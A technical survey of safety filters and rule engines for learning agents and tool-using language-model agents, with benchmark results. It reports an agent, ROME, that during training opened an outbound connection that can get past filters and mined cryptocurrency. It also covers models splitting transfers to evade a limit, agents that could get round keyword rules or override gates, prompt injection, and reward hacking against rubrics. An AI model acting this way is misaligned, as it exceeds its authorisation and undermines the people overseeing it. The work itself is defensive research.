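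Singletary and colleagues report complete success, although the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The guardrails capped the *commanded* g-force, and the real aircraft overshot the command because its response was more complicated than the model's. The hard constraint in the software therefore did not strictly limit the g-force on the aircraft. Setting the cap below the true limit would have helped.

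The evidence for learning agents comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested an optimising filter on a detailed model of the X-62A flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. After tuning, the filter prevented violations in simulation.

### Agents that depend on the filter

An agent that trains with a filter may never learn to be safe without it, as happened in most of Könighofer and colleagues' *Snake* experiments. Hamilton and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres from the target to 0.2 m/s at the target.

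The researchers evaluated each agent with its filter on and off. These are the success rates for one algorithm, PPO, with a filter that simulates the back-up and switches to it:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
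| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without a penalty for filter interventions succeeded far less often once the filter was off. They had no incentive to learn the speed limit, since the filter slowed them down without penalty. Penalising interventions reduced this dependence on the filter in two dimensions, and in three dimensions the penalised agents did as well without the filter as with it.

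Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is partly due to chance, citing the large standard deviations in their results. The standard deviations of the success rates are weak evidence for this, because a yes-or-no outcome with a 34 percent success rate has a standard deviation of 0.47, the figure they report, even if every agent is equally good. The rewards in two-dimensional docking are better evidence, since they also varied much more with the filter off.

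Across all the experiments, training without a filter and penalising violations was the most effective method. This is an option only where violations during training do no harm, as in a simulator. Where violations do cause harm, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with a filter and penalising the agent when the filter intervenes. They also found that agents learned better with filters that switch at the last moment than with filters that make small early corrections, probably because the agents could explore more widely.

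*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports more favourable results for training with a filter. Its agents control a system and choose how long to wait before the next command. Longer waits reduce communication. Without the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed further from their targets.

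The filter therefore improved the agents' performance, but in one test an agent relied on it heavily. When the researchers fixed the waiting time on the pendulum and let the agent learn only the control command, the filter intervened with its back-up at 80.6 percent of steps.

On the X-62A, a safety trip disengages the agent entirely, so an agent that relied on trips to stay within flight limits would be disengaged repeatedly. A filter that makes small corrections can hide an agent's reliance on it, because the flight continues normally. Engineers who use such a filter should record how often it intervenes and how large its corrections are.

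### Tasks with deadlines

Barrier functions can also enforce tasks that the agent must complete on time. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, state such tasks in *signal temporal logic*, which adds time windows to the operators of temporal logic. In one of their simulations, a robot must recharge regularly while it learns to monitor a region:

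$$G_{[0,210]}\,F_{[0,90]}\,(\text{charger}_1 \vee \text{charger}_2).$$

From every time step between 0 and 210, the robot must reach one of two moving chargers within 90 steps. The water tank's shield could not enforce a requirement that something "eventually" happen, but this requirement has a deadline, so it has definitely been violated if the robot hasn't reached a charger when the time runs out.

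The barrier function for reaching a charger measures spare time:

$$b = \tau - \frac{d + w\tau}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the time left, $d$ is the distance to the charger, and $w$ is the charger's top speed. The robot's top speed is $u_{\max}$, and disturbances such as wind can slow it by up to $d_{\max}$. The formula assumes the charger moves away as fast as it can.

Suppose the charger is 100 metres away and can move 1 metre per step, while the robot can cover 3 metres per step after disturbances. With 90 steps left, $b = 90 - 190/3$, or about 27 spare steps. If the robot stays 100 metres away, $b$ reaches zero with 50 steps left, and the robot must then head straight for the charger. The filter starts correcting the robot before then, just as the altitude filter slows a descent before the aircraft reaches the floor. When there are several tasks, the program finds a feasible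 order and enforces the tightest deadline.

The robot followed the recharging rule in 99.56 percent of cases during learning. In a harder simulation, where it also had to visit two randomly moving targets and stay at each for ten steps, the rate was 95.2 percent. In both simulations, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained one because it had to leave the region it was monitoring.

In most failures, the robot arrived late. When it can't move fast enough to satisfy the barrier condition, the program relaxes the condition by an amount $\epsilon$, with a large penalty. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot is then at most $\epsilon/\gamma$ steps late, where $\gamma$ is the rate constant. But the program sets $\epsilon$ as it runs, so the theorem doesn't give the designer a maximum delay in advance. The proof also assumes a vehicle that can move in any direction at once. A fighter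 has to turn first, so its barrier function would have to account for turning time.

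## Rules for the tool calls of language-model agents: the ROME incident and the FORGE rule engine

Engineers can list a fighter aircraft's controls and set a limit for each one. This is harder to do for a language-model agent, which acts by calling *tools*, programs that read files, send email or run code. A tool that runs code can do almost anything the computer can, so an agent that uses only permitted tools may still do things nobody authorised.

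### Unrequested mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how this happened with ROME, a coding agent that a team affiliated with Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning. In each episode, ROME worked on a task in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could edit files, call tools and run code. It earned a reward only if its solution passed all the tests. The sandbox software restricted network access, though the paper's account of the incident doesn't list the permitted connections.

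Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers used to train ROME, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared their times with the training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. ROME had connected to an outside computer in a way that can bypass filters on incoming traffic, and had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been told to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

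The paper calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how mining would help an agent pass programming tests. The reward may explain why these actions could persist. If an episode included some mining but ended with all tests passed, it still earned the full reward, so training would make the agent's actions in that episode more likely, including the mining. This doesn't explain why the agent first tried mining.

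In response, the team built training tasks with traps. In one coding task, changing a protected system file looks like a convenient shortcut. The team then generated solutions that avoided the traps, for use in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers also tightened restrictions, but the paper describes only data and training measures. Training on safe examples makes such conduct less likely, but a network restriction can block it if the agent still attempts it.

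### What an agent can do and what it may do

ROME was authorised to solve programming tasks, but it could take any action its code could carry out on those servers. An agent that learns by trial and error may, over many episodes, find actions that are possible but not authorised.

Default deny reduces this gap. If a coding sandbox may contact only the server that supplies software packages, a connection to any other computer fails, even one that nobody anticipated.

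Telling the agent the rules is a weaker protection. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older open models with a rule that capped transfers at $1,000 and banned splitting payments to get around the limit. When the models could only answer in text, Llama 3.1 never broke the rule, but Mistral 7B suggested violations in up to 18 percent of cases, depending on the kind of request. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports perfect compliance for both. When the models could make transfers themselves, Llama violated the rule or tried to in 63 percent of ordinary requests. If the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, the rate was 85 percent for Llama and 76 percent for Mistral.

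In one example, a model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had them. Each transfer was within the limit, so a rule applied to one call at a time would allow both.

### An event graph and a set of rules

FORGE, called PCAS in an earlier version of the work, can take earlier events into account. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a monitor that intercepts each action before it takes effect. FORGE keeps an *event graph* of messages, tool calls and tool results, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. For example, when a language model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's context.

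The rules are in Datalog, a declarative language that computer scientists developed for querying databases. Here is a small specification that forbids messages to outsiders once a private file has influenced the agent:

```
Private(e) :- PrivateResult(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Private(d).

Allow(a)   :- ReadFile(a).
Allow(a)   :- SendEmail(a).
Deny(a)    :- SendEmail(a), External(a), Private(a).
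```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line marks the contents of a private file as private. The second extends the mark to any event that depends on a private one. Because this line refers to itself, it can follow a chain of influence of any length. The last line denies an email if it goes to an outside address and depends on something private.

Suppose a user asks an agent to confirm to a supplier that an invoice has arrived, look up the payment date in a private budget file, and send the supplier the date. The agent makes three calls:

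1. It emails the supplier that the invoice has arrived. The address is external, but the email depends only on the user's request and the agent's instructions. FORGE derives "allow" and not "deny", so it releases the email.
2. It reads the budget file. FORGE derives "allow", and the "deny" rule covers only email, so the agent gets the file. The graph now contains a private result.
3. It emails the supplier that payment will arrive on Friday. The model wrote this message with the budget file in front of it, so the file's contents have an arrow to the message, and the message has an arrow to the call. FORGE derives `Private` for the message and then for the call. It now derives both "allow" and "deny", and "deny" wins. FORGE blocks the email and sends the agent an explanation.

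If the agent tried to delete a file, no rule would apply, and FORGE would use the operator's chosen default. With default deny, FORGE releases an action only if it derives "allow" and does not derive "deny".

The third email may be harmless, since it reveals only a date. FORGE tracks what *may* have influenced an action, so it treats everything the model writes after reading the file as private. To permit some of these emails, the designer could add `not Approved(a)` to the last line. Datalog treats a missing fact as false, so FORGE would still block an email unless it had a record of approval. Palumbo and colleagues use a similar rule in one of their case studies, where an agent may share project data with a client only after a vice president approves.

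Rules can also total quantities across an agent's actions. In another case study, FORGE totals the lines of code an agent has changed without a passing security scan, and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000. A similar rule could catch payments that are split to stay under a limit.

Like the action masks of Varricchione and colleagues, these rules depend only on past events. Unlike the water tank's shield, FORGE does not check whether a permitted call will lead to a dead end. This limitation matters less for email than for the tank, which can overflow while the controller does nothing. Because an unsent email leaks nothing, refusing a call is usually safe.

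Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE blocks every action its rules deny, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and the facts in its database are correct. Code can bypass the interception by opening a network connection directly instead of through the software libraries that FORGE monitors. ROME ran its own code, so a rule engine that checks tool calls might have recorded only that the agent was running a program. A similar agent would also need a network that blocks every connection not explicitly allowed.

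### Tests with and without FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on four kinds of task:

- An agent had to summarise a document and email the summary. In the attack version, the document contained planted instructions to send secret merger plans to an outsider, a technique known as prompt injection. The unprotected agent had instructions not to leak data.
- Customer-service agents for an airline and a shop handled bookings, refunds and order changes under long written rules. This benchmark, τ²-Bench, has 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, and three recent models attempted each task four times.
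- Several agents together assessed whether a type of drug was associated with a health problem. They needed a supervisor's approval to query official drug labels.
- AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, gave an agent banking, travel and office tasks. The table compares agents that all used a simple defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Test | Violations without / with FORGE | Tasks completed without / with FORGE | Mean time without / with FORGE |
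|---|---|---|---|
| Secret files | 5 of 5 trials / 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 | 5.3 s / 7.6 to 11.1 s |
| Airline | – | 74.7% / 81.5% | 67.1 s / 70.7 s |
| Retail | – | 86.3% / 87.4% | 63.8 s / 63.6 s |
| Drug research | 40 unauthorised queries / 0 | 15 of 15 / 15 of 15 | 59.4 s / 67.3 s |
| AgentDojo | 14.1% of attacks succeeded / 0.9% | 83.7% / 62.5% | 5.9 s / 7.7 s |

The zero violation counts are less impressive than they look because FORGE blocks whatever its rules deny, and a blocked attempt doesn't count as a violation. Attempts can be much more common than completed violations. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, on tasks that required arithmetic, Llama tried to make a prohibited transfer in 82 percent of cases when the software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41 percent when it didn't.

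AgentDojo is a harder test because the benchmark, rather than FORGE's own rules, defines a successful attack. FORGE stopped nearly all attacks but also prevented many legitimate tasks. With a simpler filter, in which a language model picks the permitted tools from the user's request, 3.1 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4 percent of tasks. Compared with this filter, FORGE lowered the attack success rate by about two percentage points and the task completion rate by about eleven.

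The airline results show that blocking actions can also help an agent complete its task. When FORGE blocked an action, it told the agent why, so the agent could correct itself. The success rate rose by 31 percentage points on the combinations of task and model where FORGE blocked at least one action. Gemini was an exception. Its overall success rate on airline tasks fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent, which may be chance.

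The median time to check a call was under a millisecond in the customer-service tests. Most of the delay in the drug-research test came from agents retrying after FORGE blocked them.

### How much of the run a rule can refer to

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is simpler and gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a different action or have the model review its plan. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead, so AgentSpec does not use default deny.

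*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), bases its rules on the name and arguments of a tool call. A rule might permit Slack messages only to Alice. Progent checks prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that no rule permits. An organisation can set fixed rules in ranked layers, and a lower layer cannot permit what a higher one forbids.

A language model writes Progent's other rules for each task, based on the user's request, and revises them as the agent finds out more. Planted text could influence these revisions, so a logic solver compares the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow, a revision $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

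$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Limiting Slack messages to Alice meets this condition. Adding permission to send email does not, so it requires approval.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. The result is therefore evidence that the model wrote good rules, but not that the approval step works.

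VIGIL's rules can refer to the order of events in a whole run and to the values that pass between them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. The agent has to estimate how the camera moved, validate the estimate, and then use it to find moving objects. In one run, it validated the final output but not the estimate. Each call looked harmless, and a rule that required only "some validation" could have accepted the check on the final output. VIGIL's rule contains a variable $x$ and requires that if a step uses $x$, an earlier step must have validated that same $x$.

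VIGIL can also require that an action be followed by another, such as a clean-up step. It can check such a rule only at the end of the run, when it is too late to block anything.

Li and colleagues compared three of these systems and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 72 runs that broke a rule and 80 that did not:

| System | What its rules can refer to | Violating runs found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
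|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The current event and conditions at that moment | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | The tool's name and arguments | 40 | 47 |
| FORGE | The call and any earlier event that may have influenced it | Not tested | Not tested |
| VIGIL | The order of events and the values that pass between them | 69 | 8 |
| Judge model | Anything in the record of the run | 48 | 5 |

The test favours VIGIL because many of the violations depend on several steps. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the four systems scored within about four points of each other on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms.

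Default deny caused Progent's 47 false alarms, all of which were harmless calls missing from its list of permissions. A designer can list everything a water valve may do, but it is hard to list every harmless command that a coding agent might need.

Li and colleagues also describe PCAS as unable to enforce rules about earlier events. This description does not fit FORGE, which has an event graph so that it can enforce such rules.

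### Plain-language rules and a judge model

Some rules are hard to state in terms of tools, arguments and labels. For example, a company may forbid sending out unreleased financial results, but the recipient's address doesn't show whether an email contains any.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Google preview feature in which a second language model checks each proposed call against the company's plain-language rules and the user's request. The call runs only if it passes both checks.

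Google's example is a finance agent that can search files, send email and delete drafts. The company's one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The company's rule does not mention deletion, but the judge blocks the call because the user never asked to delete anything.

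FORGE could catch the email to the investor if someone had labelled the results file as private. It would also block a harmless email that the agent wrote after reading that file, and it would miss results that someone had pasted into the conversation without a label. A judge can read the email and tell these cases apart. The deletion is harder for fixed rules because the finance agent sometimes needs to delete drafts, so a general rule has to permit it. Only rules written for the particular task, like Progent's, would not allow it.

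But a judge's verdicts can vary, and Google recommends testing the rules in a dry run, which blocks nothing, before enforcing them. The judge also needs the relevant facts. If a rule depends on the date of an earnings announcement, someone has to put the date in the agent's instructions. The feature does not check streamed responses, so Google Cloud tells users in *Configure semantic governance policies* to call the model without streaming. Because the judge reads the conversation, planted text that misleads the agent might mislead the judge as well. The judge in Li and colleagues' test, a different model, missed a third of the violations even though it could see the whole run.

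Google Cloud presents the judge as an addition to fixed access rules. FORGE can combine the two in one specification, because a Datalog rule can include a question to a language model. In a test with a personal assistant, a manager's agent asked when Alex was free. The first answer mentioned medical appointments and a dinner with his parents. FORGE blocked it under a rule that used a model to check whether an answer gave reasons for being busy. The second answer gave only the times. Fixed rules determined which agents could ask each other questions, so a mistake by the model could let an answer reveal too much but could not open a new channel between agents.

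### Errors in turning prose into rules

Most organisations already have written rules, and a language model can translate them into Datalog or a similar language. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may leave out a clause, add a rule the text does not support, or misstate a condition. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

In Li and colleagues' example of a missing condition, the original text restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk". VIGIL therefore raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment.

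If the translator drops a condition from a prohibition, as it did here, the rule blocks too much and users will probably complain. If it drops a condition from a permission, or leaves out a whole prohibition, the rules allow too much and nobody may notice until something goes wrong. Testing whether agents can still do their work therefore finds only some of the errors.

FORGE's airline rules contain a loose condition of this second kind. The agent must have the user's confirmation before it changes a reservation, but the confirmation can come from any earlier point in the conversation and does not have to be about that reservation. A customer who says yes to one booking therefore satisfies the confirmation requirement for cancelling another.

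Wang and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's o1 model could write AgentSpec rules. For household robots, about 96 percent of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the hazards. For self-driving cars, its rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios, and they also erred towards allowing too much.

Sometimes the written rules themselves are incomplete. Li and colleagues found that instructions for one of NVIDIA's tools set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting a failed job to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, which a faithful translation of the instructions into formal rules would have preserved.

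Google's judge applies the prose directly, without translating it. A reviewer can inspect a Datalog rule in advance but not the judge's interpretation, because the judge interprets the prose anew at every call.

### Enforcement during training

The published tests of AgentSpec, Progent, FORGE and VIGIL all used already trained models, and Google offers its judge for deployed agents. None of this work shows what happens when an agent learns under these rules, although ROME's behavior arose during training.

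Training with such a system should be simpler in one respect than training with a shield that replaces actions. When the water tank's shield keeps the valve open, the agent has to learn from an action it did not choose. A blocked tool call usually returns an error message, so the agent can learn that its own choice led to an error. Developers could also use the system's verdicts to score the agent's compliance.

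However, training can also teach an agent to get around the rules, because if it does so and then completes its task, the reward makes that behaviour more likely. In FORGE's coding case study, one rule stops the agent from publishing code that has not passed a security scan. The rule detects publishing by checking whether the command contains the words "git push". An agent trained under this rule could learn to publish its code through a script whose name doesn't contain those words.

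## One specification to score, block and train: AgentLTL

Rule engines such as FORGE and Progent only block tool calls. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) use one set of rules to score a finished run, stop a tool call before it takes effect, and supply part of the reward during training. They argue that separate specifications drift apart, so a developer may train an agent on one version of the rules and enforce another.

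### Rules about a run of tool calls

AgentLTL treats a run as a list of tool calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position. A rule is a formula that is either true or false of the whole list. Formulas have three kinds of parts:

- Predicates describe calls. One predicate is true if the agent called a certain tool, others if it called the tool exactly three times, with certain arguments, or before another tool. Developers can add their own predicates as small programs.
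- Temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually" work as they do for the water tank, except that a run of tool calls comes to an end.
- Quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") range over values that appear in the run, such as file names.

For example, $G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$ means that whenever the agent searches, it must cite something at that step or later. With a quantifier, a rule can require the agent to close every file it opens, so closing one file twice doesn't make up for leaving another open.

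The search formula works only if "search" means "the current call is a search". AgentLTL's built-in predicate `Called` is true if the tool appears anywhere in the run, so a rule written with it would also accept an agent that cites first and searches afterwards. To require an order, a designer can use predicates that compare positions, such as `Before`.

### The compliance score

Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$. If $V$ is the set of broken rules, the compliance score is

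$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose a task has three rules. The agent must choose the right branch of a procedure (weight 2), call the tools in the right order (weight 3) and make the right number of calls (weight 3). Breaking only the first rule gives a score of $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. Breaking only the second or only the third gives 0.625. A program computes the score without a judge model, so the same run always gets the same score.

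The benchmark's specifications are much longer. In one example, the weights add up to 46.5, and rules about the order and number of calls make up about 73 percent of that. Elkoussy and Perez gave low weights to rules about exact values because one early arithmetic mistake can break many of them at once.

### Rules that cannot be decided early

To decide whether to block a call, the gate adds it to the run so far and checks whether any rule is now certain to fail. A *bad prefix* is the beginning of a run that will break a rule however the run continues. "Never delete a file" has bad prefixes because a single deletion breaks the rule. "Cite within three steps of searching" also has them because the rule fails once three steps have passed without a citation. "Eventually cite" has none because the agent may still cite at the next step. Like VIGIL, AgentLTL checks rules without bad prefixes only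 after the run has ended.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by treating the end of the run as an action. Its shield blocks the agent's final "done" call while any duty is unmet. If the task is to book a trip, for example, the agent can't finish until a booking has succeeded. The shield also plans ahead, like the one for the water tank.

Whenever MENTOR refuses a call, it suggests one that would help. An agent that tries to book a train too early is told which rule it broke and advised to check the distance first. Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. On airline tasks, the share solved rose from 34 to 61 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55 to 64 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, it rose from 21 to 40 percent for GPT-5.4 mini but only from 23 to 26 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.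 When guards blocked calls without suggesting anything, agents often repeated the same blocked call.

MENTOR stops blocking "done" after a preset number of calls, so it does not guarantee that the agent fulfils its duties. No shield could always guarantee this, because some duties can be impossible to fulfil, such as booking a flight when every flight is full.

### Blocking seven models

Elkoussy and Perez tested AgentLTL's gate on twelve kinds of task that take between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools do integer arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so an agent can't guess the procedure from the names. In one task, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results.

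Seven models each made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, the program only scored the finished run. With *block-and-warn*, the gate refused a call that broke a rule and explained why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. With *soft-block*, the agent could not override a refusal this way, and the gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

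| Model | Compliance: no gate / block-and-warn / soft-block | Correct answers: no gate / block-and-warn / soft-block |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.717 / 0.623 | 33% / 30% / 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.961 / 0.877 | 51% / 91% / 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.829 / 0.799 | 43% / 40% / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.867 / 0.530 | 56% / 79% / 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.896 / 0.937 | 99% / 84% / 91% |
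| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.823 / 0.739 | 94% / 71% / 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.891 / 0.724 | 83% / 77% / 60% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance in five of the seven models. According to the paper's text, soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but in its figures soft-block was worst for three models on compliance and for five on correct answers.

Block-and-warn raised average accuracy by about two percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. The other five models gave fewer correct answers than without the gate, although the paper says that block-and-warn helped most models on accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy dropped from 94 to 71 percent. Without the gate, it had usually found the right answer while passing only 15 percent of the checks on the overall order of calls. These tools have no side effects, so the order often makes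 no difference to the answer, and the gate probably interrupted a method that worked.

The gate may also have blocked too much. A rule that the agent must at some point call a tool with certain arguments has no bad prefix, since the right call may still come. By the paper's definition, the gate should have checked such rules only at the end, yet they account for 61,111 of the roughly 135,000 interventions under block-and-warn.

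Agents used the override in only about 2 percent of interventions, but none of these models had trained with the gate. An agent trained with the gate and rewarded for correct answers could learn to override every block by repeating the call.

### When stopping a run does harm

When a run ends early in the arithmetic tasks, the only loss is a correct answer, but in other tasks it can do more damage. For example, an agent moving a customer to another flight might cancel the old booking and then break a rule three times while trying to make the new one. If the gate ends the run at that point, the customer has no flight.

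Ending a run also turns every unfinished duty into a violation. "Rebook whatever you cancel" was still open when the gate ended the run, which made it impossible to fulfil. Refusing one email, as with FORGE, is usually safe, but abandoning a procedure halfway may not be. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge this and say the right response may be to undo earlier steps or call in a person, depending on the task, but their two settings do neither. A specification for such tasks needs a fallback, like the drone's, and the safe fallback changes as the run progresses.

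### Training on the score

For the training study, Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 examples built from 15 simplified procedures. The model attempted each example 16 times, and the training algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored better than the others. The reward was

$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,A + 0.25\,e^{-d}.$$

$A$ is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The distance $d$ counts the edits needed to turn the agent's calls into a reference solution. A wrong argument counts as half an edit, and an extra, missing or wrong tool as a whole one. A run with one wrong argument and one extra call therefore has $d = 1.5$ and scores $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$ for this term, before weighting.

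| Test | Compliance before / after | Correct answers before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained procedures, new numbers | 0.564 / 0.850 | 4.8% / 67.5% |
| Two procedures left out of training | 0.628 / 0.803 | 7.7% / 46.2% |
| Trained procedures, new tool names | 0.647 / 0.772 | 23.1% / 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 / 0.775 | 13.4% / 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model had often cycled through the tools without making progress. The gains with new tool names and with procedures left out of training suggest that the model learned something about following procedures in general. This evidence is limited because each of the two tests had only 39 tasks, and the left-out procedures shared elements such as loops and branches with the training procedures.

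The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution. Elkoussy and Perez don't report a run that used only those two terms, so some of the gain might have occurred without the compliance score.

After training, the model still got no correct answers on one kind of task, which combines nested loops with branching. On a simpler nested-loop procedure, it fell from six correct answers out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the untrained model had passed almost vacuously, with short runs that satisfied loose rules. That could explain its high compliance, but not its six correct answers.

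### The price of breaking a rule

Every violation lowers this reward, but a correct answer can outweigh the penalty. In the specification with weights 2, 3 and 3, breaking the branch rule lowers $C$ by 0.25 and the reward by 0.125. A correct answer earns 0.225 more than a wrong one in the right format, so an agent that can get the right answer only by breaking the branch rule gains 0.1 by doing so. The distance term might outweigh this gain, but it hardly changes once a run differs from the reference in several places.

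Adding rules, even sensible ones, reduces the penalty for breaking each existing rule, and the designer may not notice. In the example whose weights add up to 46.5, the penalty for breaking a rule of weight 2 is only about 0.02.

Partial credit helps during training, because an agent that earned no reward until it obeyed every rule might never start learning. But it also turns the constraint into *reward shaping*, extra reward that steers the agent towards good behaviour. This has the same weakness as the drone's fixed penalty.

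Training a model against a *rubric*, a checklist that a judge model uses to grade answers, can raise its checklist score while making its answers worse by other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with a weighted sum of checklist items as the reward. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

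The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When they grouped the same items so that an answer earned credit only for meeting every item in a group, the model recovered about a third of the loss.

More accurate checking would not solve this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat the original when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without the rubric. AgentLTL's checks are exact, but they also feed into a weighted sum, and nobody can write a rule for every way a run might go wrong.

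The gate is therefore still necessary after training. It refuses a forbidden call no matter how well the agent obeys the other rules. On the full benchmark, the trained model still broke rules that made up more than a fifth of the total weight. Elkoussy and Perez tested the gate and the training separately, so it is unclear how well the two methods work together. In Neufeld's small Pac-Man maze, the agent with both compliance training and a supervisor did best.

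However, if a rule in the shared specification is wrong, the agent learns to follow it, the gate enforces it, and the agent scores well for following it. A team would need a separate test, such as a review by people who know the procedure, to find the error.

### Obeying a rule by doing nothing

An agent that never searches satisfies the rule that every search must lead to a citation, which logicians call *vacuous* satisfaction. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this when they asked three models where certain functions and classes were defined in 16 software projects. The *grounding* rule required every file or function named in an answer to have appeared in a file the agent had read. The answer "I don't know" passes because it doesn't name any files or functions.

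A stricter prompt told the models to refuse if they hadn't found the answer. For Gemma-4-31B, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from about 2 to 13 percent, but 71 percent of those answers were refusals. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share rose from zero to about 4 percent, and 92 percent of those were refusals. No model gave answers that were both correct and grounded more than about 4 percent of the time. If grounding were the only reward, a model could receive the maximum reward by refusing every question.

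In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) offers a test for this. In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake under the rule that if it visits a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits both squares, and the other avoids "act". To tell them apart, Bacchiani makes "reset" impossible in the formula and checks each path again. The path that avoids "act" still passes, which shows that it satisfied the rule without relying on the reset requirement.

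The same test would expose the refusals, which pass the grounding rule even if no file counts as evidence. A designer can then add a rule that requires the agent to search or answer. AgentLTL's arithmetic tasks already require a certain number of calls. Correct answers rose along with compliance during training, which suggests that the model didn't learn to score well by doing little.

### Safety rubrics for agents

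*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on rubrics that cover the agent's choice of tools, tool arguments, final response and helpfulness. A rubric might forbid a tool, cap the number of calls or ban passwords from the arguments. GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each training task. Programs check every item except whether the agent refused, which a judge model decides.

The researchers averaged the agents' rates of unsafe behaviour across four safety benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, while a score for ordinary tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5. The average rate of unsafe behaviour fell less for GLM-4.7-Flash, from 37.1 to 28.2 percent. Individual results varied widely. After training, almost no attacks hidden in tool results succeeded against Qwen3-8B, but 47 percent of attacks placed directly in the prompt still did.

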